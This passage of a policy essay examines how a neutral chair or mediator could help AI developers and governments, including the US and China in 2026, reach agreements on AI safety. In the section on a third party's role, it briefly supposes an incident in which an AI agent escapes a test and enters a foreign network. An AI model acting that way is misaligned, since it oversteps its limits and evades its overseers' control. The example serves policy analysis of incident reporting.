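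Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, used a simpler game where a sender knows a secret and a receiver acts on what the sender reports. One kind of sender wants the receiver to recognise it, while the other, reluctant kind does better if the receiver stays unsure. In direct talks with a trusting receiver, a reluctant sender earns 10 points by telling the truth and 80 by posing as the other kind.

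The mediator is a program that always passes on an admission from a reluctant sender. When the other kind of sender identifies itself, the program replaces its message with the reluctant sender's message half the time. A receiver who gets this message can't tell which kind of sender it came from and does best to take a cautious middle course, which gives a reluctant sender 130 points. A reluctant sender who lies is equally likely to get 80 or 130 points, an average of 105, so it does better by telling the truth.

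In direct talks, 39% of reluctant senders revealed their reluctance in the first ten of 60 rounds, but only 12% did so in the last ten, so senders learned to conceal it. With the mediator, the share hardly changed over time and was 75% in the last ten rounds.

The gains in points were moderate, about 6% for both senders and receivers. Receivers averaged 90 points with the mediator, but they could have averaged 95 by ignoring every message. Roughly a fifth of players behaved as if there were no mediator. The receivers among them treated the reluctant message as certainly true, although the program had often inserted it.

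The published version of *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023) reports that mediation helped with several wordings of the messages but failed with one that didn't fit the mediator's procedure. A chair may need to explain how she will use an answer before she asks for it, and to word the question to match that use.

In a third experiment, on whistleblowing, Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder also found that a mediator improved the flow of information, according to *Mediated Talk*, an overview of the field by Blume, Lai and Lim (2024). Mediation therefore brought more candour in all three settings. In the game that Blume and colleagues designed, the receiver could act alone on the better information, but in the conflict experiment both players had to accept a deal, and many deals failed at that step.

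### Mediation in international crises

The International Crisis Behavior project keeps records of crises since 1918. It defines a crisis as a situation in which a government sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and faces a higher risk of violence. Fey and Ramsay cite a count showing that third parties mediated 30% of the crises between 1918 and 1996. The share reached almost two thirds in 1990–96, but Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld found in *Mediating complex crises* (2019) that mediation had since become less common.

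Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues found in *Mediating International Crises* (2003) that mediated crises ended in compromise and agreement more often than unmediated ones. They also ran experiments in which people negotiated a crisis with or without a mediator. Mediation again led to more agreements, as well as shorter crises and more satisfied parties. These results are more encouraging than those of Casella and colleagues, perhaps partly because the mediators in the experiments were trained.

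*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation. Facilitators host talks and help the parties communicate, formulators propose terms, and manipulators use threats or rewards to make a deal more attractive. Manipulation did the most to bring about formal agreements, while facilitation did the most for lasting reductions in tension. A neutral chair in AI talks can facilitate and formulate, but she usually can't manipulate because she has no threats or rewards to use.

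In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) studied crises from 1918 to 2001 and concluded that mediation helps the parties find acceptable terms in the short run but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. In *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013), he explains that outside pressure creates artificial incentives to settle. Once the third party loses interest or influence, the parties may no longer want the deal.

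Beardsley's starkest example is Rwanda. Third parties pressed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force to guarantee them. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and the talks had excluded the extremist militias that later carried out the genocide of 1994. In Aceh, by contrast, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no power to reward or punish the Indonesian government or the rebels. He helped them write an agreement that turned the rebels into a legitimate political movement. But the 2004 tsunami and the army's advances had already pushed both sides towards peace, and Beardsley acknowledges that a mediator without leverage may add little when the parties aren't ready to settle.

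A chair in AI talks could create artificial incentives without threatening anyone. For example, if a government signs a declaration mainly to avoid embarrassment at a summit, that reason disappears when the summit ends.

### Why hard cases distort the record

Crises with and without a mediator differ in other ways too, including how hard it is to reach agreement. *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2019) gives preliminary estimates for 1990–2015. When states acted through proxies, such as armed groups, mediation was more likely (69%, compared with 35% without proxies), but a formal agreement was less likely (13%, compared with 35%).

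This can hide a benefit. Suppose mediation raises the chance of a formal agreement by ten percentage points in every crisis, and half of all crises involve proxies. The figures below are invented, except for the shares mediated in the first two rows, but they fit the estimates.

| | Share mediated | Agreement without a mediator | Agreement with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies involved | 69% | 6% | 16% |
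| No proxies | 35% | 31% | 41% |
| **All crises** | **52%** | **23%** | **24%** |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that mediation hardly works. The same bias could make mediated agreements look fragile, since bitter disputes are more likely to resume whoever settled them. But a mediator who takes only disputes that are close to settlement, as Aceh was, will look more effective than she is. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as proxies, but datasets seldom record how badly each side privately wanted a deal.

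Studies with a control group give a fairer comparison. Fanning, an economist who studies mediation, cites one of custody disputes between parents, in which mediation halved the time spent reaching agreement. The parents had a court to decide for them if talks failed, but states negotiating over AI have no such court.

### Proposals that can survive some lying

Confidentiality increases candour more reliably than it increases agreement, but the candour is only partial. When half the players were strong, those who told the computer they were weak were telling the truth about 85% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who claimed to be strong. Both figures are calculated from the averages in Casella and colleagues, counting silence as the computer did. If the same holds outside the lab, a chair can put more trust in a concession Birch makes in private than in Alder's private claim that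 it can't change its position.

The mediator can also do without obfuscation. In theory this produces fewer agreements, but it still works when more players lie. Casella and colleagues describe a rule of this kind that can achieve 80% peace when half the players are strong, the same as the best direct talks. Under this rule, a strong player who is offered 50 points knows that the opponent also claimed to be strong. At the levels of honesty in the experiment, a fight would be worth only about 46 points, so the player should accept as long as most other strong players do.

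The drawback is that each side can work out from the proposal what the other reported. A developer that expects its rival to learn of its weakness this way may decide not to admit it. Dropping obfuscation also does not guarantee a deal. When a third of the players were strong, the computer did not obfuscate, and more than half of those pairs still fought.

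## Judging whether a chair can help at all

Private meetings with a chair help when the parties would agree if they knew more about each other. Before setting them up, a convener should find out whether there is any deal all the parties would accept, whether hidden information is keeping them from finding it, whether they could check and keep a deal, and whether everyone who could wreck the deal is taking part. The answers will seldom be certain, but even rough ones can help the convener avoid arranging talks that can't succeed.

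### Is there a deal to find?

A party's spending is better evidence of what it would accept than its public statements are. If Alder says it can't accept more than 30 days of safety review but has just hired a testing firm for 60-day reviews, its real limit is probably at least 60. If a party is a government, the convener can look at bills before its parliament and other agreements it has signed. She can also ask each party what it will do if the talks fail. A party with a detailed and attractive plan is less likely to settle than one with no plan.

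Another test is to show each party the same rough draft separately and ask whether it would sign if all the others did. This distinguishes dislike of the terms from fear of being the only one to accept them.

A chair is least likely to help when one party would rather have no agreement than any text another party could accept. The convener can then look for a second issue to trade against the first, or wait until something changes. It is also a bad sign if a party benefits from the talks themselves, for example because they give a government an excuse to postpone a law, since that party may attend every meeting without ever signing.

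### Information problems and commitment problems

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some settlement should leave both better off. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might not reach it. The first is an information problem, in which each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually offer something else in exchange.

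One of Fearon's commitment problems arises when power is shifting. Suppose Alder leads today and both companies know that Birch will overtake it in two years. Birch promises to keep respecting Alder's interests then, but once ahead it will have no reason to do so. Alder may therefore prefer to race now, while it can still win. Neither company is hiding anything, so a chair who met them separately would learn nothing that could help.

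To tell the two problems apart, a convener can imagine that every party's limits became public overnight. If the parties would then sign, the obstacle was information. If they would still refuse because of what a rival might do next year, the obstacle was commitment. Their objections are also a clue, since a developer with an information problem tends to argue about the number of days, while one with a commitment problem asks how it would find out about a secret training run. The chair can't settle that worry by asking the rival in private whether it will comply, because a rival that plans to cheat will also say yes.

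### A slowdown that is hard to check

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are considering a one-year agreement not to train larger models. The invented values below are the same for both companies, and both know them.

| What happens | Value to Birch |
|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 60 |
| No agreement, and both race | 40 |
| Birch trains in secret and Alder never notices | 90 |
| Alder catches Birch, and both race | 40 |

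Both companies prefer the agreement to a race, so a zone of agreement exists. But if Alder has only a 40% chance of noticing a secret training run, cheating is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 to Birch, compared with 60 for keeping its word. Alder has the same incentive, so each expects the other to cheat and they race.

If a party would gain *g* from an undetected breach and lose *l* from a detected one, it will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection, *d*, is high enough:

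```
d  ≥  g / (g + l)
```

Here *g* is 30 and *l* is 20, so detection must be at least 60% likely. Better inspections would raise *d*, and penalties would raise *l*. Shorter stages could leave less time to profit from a secret run. If they cut the value of an undetected breach from 90 to 70, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough.

Large training runs use many chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders might notice them, but a better training algorithm leaves no such trace. The computers can also be in another country. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in November 2026 to cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A slowdown agreement that counted only chips on each side's own territory would miss those data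 centres.

A convener can ask each party separately which inspections it would demand of others and which it would accept itself. It is a bad sign if a party would demand many but accept few. Confidentiality can help when a developer refuses inspectors for fear that they would reveal a security weakness to its rival. The developer might admit this to a chair, who could suggest that inspectors check its electricity use instead of its code. But the agreement would still need someone to carry out the checks.

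### Does the prospect of mediation reward arming?

A mediator has to offer strong parties more than weak ones, so each party has a reason to become stronger before the talks. A mediator whose job is to settle the present dispute may therefore encourage an arms race that makes later disputes more dangerous. In AI, parties that expected talks next year might rush to build larger models this year.

The working paper *Mediation and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2012) answers this objection by adding a stage to Hörner and colleagues' model of hidden strength. Before the dispute, each side secretly decides whether to pay to become strong. The mediator tries only to prevent the immediate fight and ignores her own effect on that decision. She still leaves the parties as well off as an imaginary institution that can enforce settlements and considers the effect on arming,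 but which the parties are free to stay out of. Mediation also does better than the best direct talks when arming is cheap, and equally well when it is expensive.

The earlier worked case of hidden strength, in which half of all sides are strong, helps to explain this. I calculated the figures below myself for that case, as shares of the pie before subtracting the cost of arming.

| How the sides handle the dispute | A strong side expects | A weak side expects | Reward for being strong |
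|---|---|---|---|
| They always fight | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Best direct talks | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Best mediation | 0.525 | 0.4375 | 0.0875 |

The objection is right that strong sides do better than weak ones under mediation, but their advantage is even larger without a mediator, because a mediator sometimes proposes an equal split between a strong side and a weak one. If a side had to give up 0.10 to become strong, doing so would be worthwhile if it expected direct talks but not if it expected mediation. In the table, the share of strong sides is fixed at half, but in the full model it depends on what the sides expect.

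The reply depends on the parties arming in secret. Meirowitz and colleagues point out that in Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli's earlier model, states see each other's investments before they bargain, so a mediator has no information problem to solve. AI developers are somewhere in between, since a rival can see a new data centre more easily than it can judge an unreleased model. The model behind the reply also leaves out slow consultations, during which the parties could keep building. A convener can watch for this by checking whether chip orders or planned release dates changed after the parties learned that talks were coming.

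### Who could wreck the agreement?

When a negotiation requires consensus, any party can block the text by objecting. Suppose ten developers would each gain 10 points from a common rule, but one refuses to sign without exemptions that would make the others lose 40 points in total. The other nine gain 90 points between them, so they may give in. If a second developer makes the same demand, the remaining eight would lose 80 points, which is all they gain from the rule. After a third demand, the remaining developers would lose more than they gained, so the rule would fail, although all ten would have been better off with the original text.

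A holdout may also be sincere, because the text would leave it worse off than no agreement. The chair hears "no" either way, but she can ask the holdout privately what would change its mind. If it names a clause that would cause it real difficulty, she may be able to redraft the text. If it asks for something unrelated, it is probably holding out to get something in return for signing.

It also matters whether the others could go ahead without the holdout. Nine developers can usefully report accidents to each other even if a tenth refuses. They may not be willing to slow down while the tenth takes their customers, so they need its consent to a slowdown, whatever the voting rule is.

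Some of those who could wreck an agreement may not be parties to the talks, like the militias left out of the Arusha talks on Rwanda. For each promise in a possible deal, a convener can list the ministry, company or army that would have to carry it out, and ask whether anyone has consulted it. It is also a warning sign if a delegation can't say who must approve the deal at home.

### The United States and China in 2026

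American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026, again without a neutral chair. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, set up the dialogue in September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that they held a first session that month and would hold another by the end of November.

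The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't use it.

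The two sides can use different names for the dialogue with little harm, but if they mean different things by "incident", the channel could fail to serve its purpose. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

Neither government agreed to slow development. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An opinion article in The Brussels Times suggests that a deal would be difficult because a slowdown binding both countries would preserve the American lead. China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so it would be accepting a limit just as its advantages were growing. If that is right, a slowdown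 could fail even if neither side is hiding anything. But the article infers these motives from economics and public statements, and either government might say something different in private.

Adding a second issue to the talks, most obviously access to American chips, might make a slowdown more attractive to China. But Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, so an offer of more H200s might be worth little. Trump has said he wants China to get only older chips.

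### What changed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither an agreement on testing nor a session of the dialogue. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep AI under human control.

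The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed more specifically that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The American broadcaster VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry did not mention military systems in its account either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. The report notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent's version covers far more operations, and the report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike.

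Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. This is a shift from September, but guardrails need not slow anything down. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

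The table applies the four questions to each possible agreement. The answers are judgements from public evidence.

| | Slowing development | Defining the incident channel | Human control of military decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is there a deal to find?** | No public sign of one | Probably; both governments want a channel | Perhaps; only Washington has described it |
| **Is hidden information the obstacle?** | Only in part | Largely: neither knows what the other would report | In part: neither knows how much the other's forces have automated |
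| **Could they check and keep it?** | Very hard, with a large reward for cheating | Hard to spot a missing report, but less to gain by hiding one | Outsiders can't easily tell who made a decision |
| **Who could wreck it?** | Developers, and countries that don't take part | Agencies and companies that know about incidents first | Commanders under pressure to act quickly |

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders in a war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The temptation to break the understanding would then be greatest in wartime, when keeping it matters most. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

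### What a third party could add

Bessent and He can already talk directly, so a third party would have to do more than carry messages. The incident channel looks like the best place to start. Each government could give a neutral host two confidential lists, one of incidents it would report and one of those it would want to hear about. The first might include an AI agent that escaped from a test and entered a foreign network, but leave out the theft of a model. The host would draft a definition of a reportable incident from those that one side would report and the other wanted to hear about, without showing either side what the other had left out.

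On military decisions, Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. A host could ask former officers from both countries to work through such scenarios and mark the point in each where a person should decide. This would make the understanding clearer, but no easier to check. On a slowdown, a third party could do little more for now than bring engineers together to study which breaches they could detect.

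Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call track-two dialogues, suit this preparatory work. The participants are usually academics, former officials and company staff who can't commit their governments. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have hosted one on AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had brought together staff from American AI companies and Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

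These meetings show that experts from both countries can agree on a text, but it is much harder to tell whether the meetings affect policy. The Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons came after years of unofficial talks about military AI, yet the two governments might have reached it without those talks. People who attend such meetings are also likely to be keener on cooperation than the officials who would have to approve a deal.

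An official neutral chair would be harder to agree on than an unofficial host. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but Trump's hostility to global regulation makes Washington unlikely to choose a UN chair. An unofficial host could start without settling that question. The leaders may next be able to approve a text at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A short definition of a reportable incident would be a more realistic goal for that meeting than a slowdown.

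## Choosing the chair and setting the mandate

Once a convener has decided that a chair could help, the parties have to agree on who it will be and what she may do, which can be a difficult negotiation in itself. A chair who knows everyone's limits can use them to find a deal, but also to pick the deal she likes best. The parties can ask an outsider with no stake, take turns in the chair themselves, appoint two co-chairs from opposing camps, or rely on a permanent official.

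### What makes a chair powerful

Governments regularly let a chair control a negotiation, even though they guard their control over decisions. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains this by three problems that can make talks among many parties break down. When there are too many proposals, the parties can't settle on what to discuss, so they let the chair manage the agenda. They hide what they could accept, so they let the chair act as a broker. They also need someone to speak for the group when it deals with outsiders, so they let the chair represent them.

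Managing the agenda sounds like clerical work, but it can decide the result. Suppose three governments will adopt one AI safety rule by majority vote, and they rank the proposals as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government A** | Testing | Incident reports | Licences |
| **Government B** | Incident reports | Licences | Testing |
| **Government C** | Licences | Testing | Incident reports |

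Two of the three governments prefer testing to incident reports, two prefer incident reports to licences, and two prefer licences to testing. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else, so they could go on voting for ever. A chair can end this by holding a vote between two proposals, then another between the winner and the third. But if each government votes for whichever proposal it prefers in each round, the proposal that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants testing can get it by starting with the other two.

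Tallberg attributes the chair's power to information and control of procedure. The parties tell the chair their limits in private, and she usually has a secretariat that knows the subject and the rules better than most delegations do. She also decides when the parties meet, who speaks and whether they work from one draft or several, and she sums up what they have agreed. Because the parties can't see everything she does, she knows better than they do how far she has shaped the result.

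This power helps the parties reach a deal, but it also lets the chair tilt the deal toward the outcome she prefers. If Alder would accept up to 75 days of safety review and Birch would accept as few as 45, a chair who knows both limits can propose any length in between. If she privately favours long reviews, she can propose 70 and truthfully tell both companies that they can accept it. Alder cannot know that 60 was also available. Tallberg expects chairs to choose the workable agreement closest to their own preference. The parties may tolerate this because even a tilted deal leaves them better off than no deal.

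How far the chair can tilt a deal depends partly on the voting rule. If everyone must agree, she has to find terms that all the parties can accept. Under majority voting, she can leave out the parties furthest from her view, or threaten to. A biased chair is therefore less dangerous in talks that require consensus, although Alder's extra ten days show that she can still do some harm.

### Germany and France in the chair

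Much of the evidence comes from the rotating Presidency of the Council of the European Union, which also negotiated the AI Act on behalf of the member governments. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) reviews this research, including two cases from Tallberg's book in which governments used the chair to pursue their own interests.

In the first half of 1999, Germany chaired the talks on Agenda 2000, a package that included farm policy reform. It controlled which options the other governments considered, and so led them to a unanimous deal that closely matched its own position paper. France was less subtle in 2000, when it chaired the conference that produced the Treaty of Nice. It presented what was effectively its own position as "compromise proposals" and used its control of the text to limit the alternatives.

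The unanimity rule should have made it hard to tilt either result. But Germany and France are two of the EU's largest members, and Häge warns that in such cases the chair's power is hard to separate from the country's. By contrast, when Germany held the chair again in 2007, it gave up its own accommodating line on Russia to build a position that more critical governments in eastern Europe could support.

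### Setting the timetable and writing the proposals

Häge distinguishes between a chair's power over scheduling, which determines which subjects get meeting time, and power over proposals, which influences what the agreement contains. Other governments react very differently to these two powers.

They mostly accept that a Presidency will schedule the subjects it cares about. The Council's handbook for Presidencies allows it, any favouritism lasts only six months, and a government works harder on its own priorities, which can benefit everyone. Häge studied meetings of the Council's working parties from 1995 to 2014 and found that, in most policy areas, changes of Presidency accounted for 10–35% of the variation over time in the area's share of meetings. Some of that variation may reflect other events in the same six months, so the Presidencies' priorities probably explain less than that.

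A chair can do lasting harm by delaying a decision. In 1999 Germany put off formally adopting an agreed law on scrapped cars until the end of its term as chair, and used the time to gather enough governments to block it. Delay could matter even more with AI, because a developer can release several models in six months, and a chair who postpones a testing rule may decide which of those models escape it.

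Biased proposals meet more resistance because they take something from one government and give it to another. The evidence on whether they work is mixed. Most case studies find that the Presidency has little influence on the content of agreements, but statistical studies find that governments get more of what they want in laws adopted during their own Presidency. The statistics may be misleading because a Presidency can shelve a law that it expects to dislike, as Britain did in 1992 with a directive on working time. Shelved laws aren't counted among those adopted during its term, so the Presidency looks more successful than it was.

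Studies of the EU budget are harder to dismiss. When governments hold the Presidency during budget talks, they receive a larger share of EU funds and direct more development aid to their former colonies. It is obvious who gains from these decisions, and Häge calls it a puzzle that the other governments allow them.

The political scientist Mareike Kleine argues that governments trust a Presidency's judgement only on questions where it has nothing to gain from its own recommendation. A convener can use this as a test for each issue, since the same chair can be credible on one and not on another. Governments might trust a chair from a country with no AI developers on how long safety reviews should last, but not on who should pay for poorer countries' access to computing power.

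### Outsiders, rotating chairs and co-chairs

When the chair rotates, parties tolerate outcomes that favor the chair because each expects a turn. Tallberg argues that governments therefore give a rotating chair more freedom than an elected one and monitor it less. A rotating chair also understands the subject because it has been negotiating the same issues as a party.

Rotating the chair works only if the parties expect the talks to last. With 27 members and six-month terms, each EU government holds the Presidency once every 13 and a half years. On that schedule, a turn in the late 2030s would do little to compensate a developer that lost out this year. Parties are also unlikely to confide in a chair that has a stake in the dispute. If Birch held the chair, Alder would never tell it that 75 days was acceptable.

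When the parties elect one of their own instead, Tallberg suggests that they can protect themselves by choosing a government that has moderate views or doesn't care much about the issue. A disinterested outsider is safer still, because she has no position of her own to favour and the parties have less to fear from confiding in her. She may also find it easier to end the talks, because she hasn't promised voters at home a success. This matters because, in the model of hidden strength, weak parties are honest only if they believe that the chair may quit. But an outsider has little to offer the parties or threaten them with, and at first she will depend on them to explain the technology to her.

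Tallberg mentions co-chairs as another form of control, because each has a reason to watch the other. If they come from opposing camps, each side has someone it trusts in the chair, and each co-chair can press her own side for concessions. But having two chairs makes confidential meetings harder. If Alder confides in one co-chair and Birch in the other, the co-chairs must pool what they know to find a deal. Each then has a reason to hold something back for her own camp, so they face the same negotiator's dilemma as the parties. If both attend every meeting, Alder has to admit its limit in front of Birch's ally. Co-chairs are therefore likely to be better at keeping the process fair than at gathering confidential information.

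### When the chair is a permanent official

A permanent official can build up more knowledge than any of these, and doesn't represent a government. The EU tried this in foreign policy after the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009. Officials from its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), began chairing many committees below the level of ministers, replacing the Presidency, which rotates every six months. The aim was to make policy more consistent over time.

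For *The Role of EEAS Chairs in Council Negotiations*, Juncos and Pomorska (2024) interviewed 40 national diplomats and EEAS chairs between 2017 and 2019 to find out why the change had disappointed. They distinguish neutrality (not taking sides) from impartiality (treating every party equally). A chair whose employer wants a particular policy can't easily be neutral but can still be impartial. They looked for partiality in the chairs' ties, in how they ran meetings and in the results.

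Many diplomats suspected the chairs of serving the EEAS, which had ambitions of its own, or the countries that had lent them to the EEAS and would employ them again. They also complained that papers arrived late, that large countries got information that small ones didn't, and that the EEAS sometimes withheld information to increase its own influence. Interviewees had fewer complaints about the results. One diplomat pointed out that the member governments would not have approved papers that ignored what they agreed on.

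The underlying difficulty was that the diplomats did not see the chair as one of them. Under rotation, a diplomat who made trouble for the chair knew that she would soon be chairing herself and need the same colleagues' help. A permanent chair could not return such help, because he or she would never be back among the diplomats. One diplomat told Juncos and Pomorska that rotation had discouraged people from saying no, and that this restraint had since gone.

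The interviews show what diplomats believed, and the diplomats may have remembered the old system too fondly. Juncos and Pomorska don't measure whether the committees reached fewer agreements. Foreign policy decisions also require unanimity, so some of the vetoes that disappointed observers would probably have happened under any chair. But parties won't tell a chair their limits unless they trust her, so even an unfounded belief that she is partial can do damage.

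The table compares the options. The entries for the outsider and the co-chairs rest more on reasoning than on studies.

| Chair | Trust | Knowledge | Leverage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disinterested outsider** | High at first | Low without expert staff | Very little | The parties ignore her |
| **Party chairing in rotation** | Good if everyone expects a turn | High | Its own resources | It favours itself, or others hide their limits from it |
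| **Co-chairs from opposing camps** | Each side trusts one | High if they share it | Each can press her own side | They bargain with each other |
| **Permanent official** | Can be low if the parties see an outsider | Highest | Control of procedure | She serves her organisation |

For confidential talks between rival AI developers, the best chair seems to be an outsider with a permanent technical staff. The staff would make up for her lack of technical knowledge. She would have no threats or rewards to use, but that matters less if her main task is to hear and compare the parties' limits. Where a deal depends on pressing one government to give something up, co-chairs from opposing camps may be more effective.

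### Does anyone believe a neutral mediator?

The case for an outsider assumes that neutrality is an advantage. Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, notes that early scholars of mediation agreed, but most had since come to believe that mediators are seldom neutral and may do best if they have a stake in the outcome. In 2003 the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained why bias can help a mediator who reports information about one side to the other. The listener can believe a mediator who shares its aims, but has no reason to believe one who wants only peace, because she will say whatever makes it more cautious.

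Suppose Birch is about to make Alder one final offer, of either 60 or 75 days. There is a two-thirds chance that Alder is flexible, in which case it would certainly accept 60 and would accept 75 with a probability of 90%. Otherwise Alder is firm and would accept only 60. Birch's limit is 45 days, so a deal at 60 is worth 15 to Birch and a deal at 75 is worth 30. The table shows the average value of each offer to Birch.

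| | Alder is firm | Alder is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch asks for 60 days** | 15 | 15 |
| **Birch asks for 75 days** | 0 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

If Birch has to guess, it asks for 75, because 2/3 × 27 = 18, which is more than 15. The talks then fail 40% of the time. Suppose a mediator has seen Alder's accounts and knows whether Alder is firm. If Birch could rely on her report, it would ask for 75 only when Alder was flexible, and the talks would fail about 7% of the time.

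A mediator who cares only about reaching a deal will always say that Alder is firm, because she wants Birch to offer 60, which never fails. Birch knows this, so it ignores her and asks for 75. But a mediator who wants long reviews as much as Birch does would lose by misleading it, so Birch can believe her when she says Alder is firm. Talks fail less often with this mediator, even though she cares less about preventing failure. Her bias has to favour Birch, the party she is advising, because a mediator biased towards Alder would also always say that Alder is firm.

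Kydd's argument depends on the mediator having information of her own. A chair who relies on private consultations knows only what Alder chooses to tell her. If she is biased toward Birch, Birch would believe her, but Alder won't tell her that it could accept 75 days, so she learns nothing worth reporting.

Such a chair can also help without vouching for anyone. In Hörner and colleagues' model, where each side's strength is hidden, both sides judge the chair's proposals by a rule they know in advance. When the hidden information is each side's own costs, the chair's bias makes no difference, because Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers both biased and neutral mediators.

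Some possible chairs of AI talks have information of their own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with several leading American developers, most of them to evaluate models before release. If the Center chaired a negotiation and told one developer that a rival was far ahead, the developer would have to ask what the Center wanted it to do. It would be safer for a testing body to show its evidence to everyone and for somebody else to hold the private consultations. Kydd's objection is strongest when a neutral mediator will meet the parties only once, because a mediator who hopes to work with them again risks her reputation by misleading them.

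### The mandate of the UN Global Dialogue

A chair's mandate should specify what she must produce, by when, and whether she may end the talks without a result. It should also specify whether she issues the outcome in her own name or the parties adopt it in theirs. This last choice matters a great deal, as the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance showed in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

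The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Neither country is home to a leading developer of advanced AI, so neither had much of its own to protect in a dispute over safety rules. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the choice of two smaller countries as an attempt to move attention away from the Western governments that usually dominate such meetings. The pair also included one richer and one poorer country, a division that matters in UN debates about access to AI.

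López and Tammsaar consulted governments, companies and civil society online and in person for six months, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments' top priority was help with building AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the meeting itself.

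The co-chairs asked people for their priorities rather than for the worst terms they would accept, which is what a chair asks for in a confessional. Nobody was going to sign anything, so participants had no walk-away points to hide. The Dialogue is therefore evidence that two small countries can run an open consultation on AI, but it did not test whether governments would trust them with secrets.

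The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs. When governments negotiate a text, each can demand changes, and those that adopt it share responsibility for the result. A co-chairs' summary doesn't need any government's consent, but it also doesn't commit any government to anything. A year earlier, the UN's telecommunications agency had ended an AI governance meeting in Geneva the same way, with the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025).

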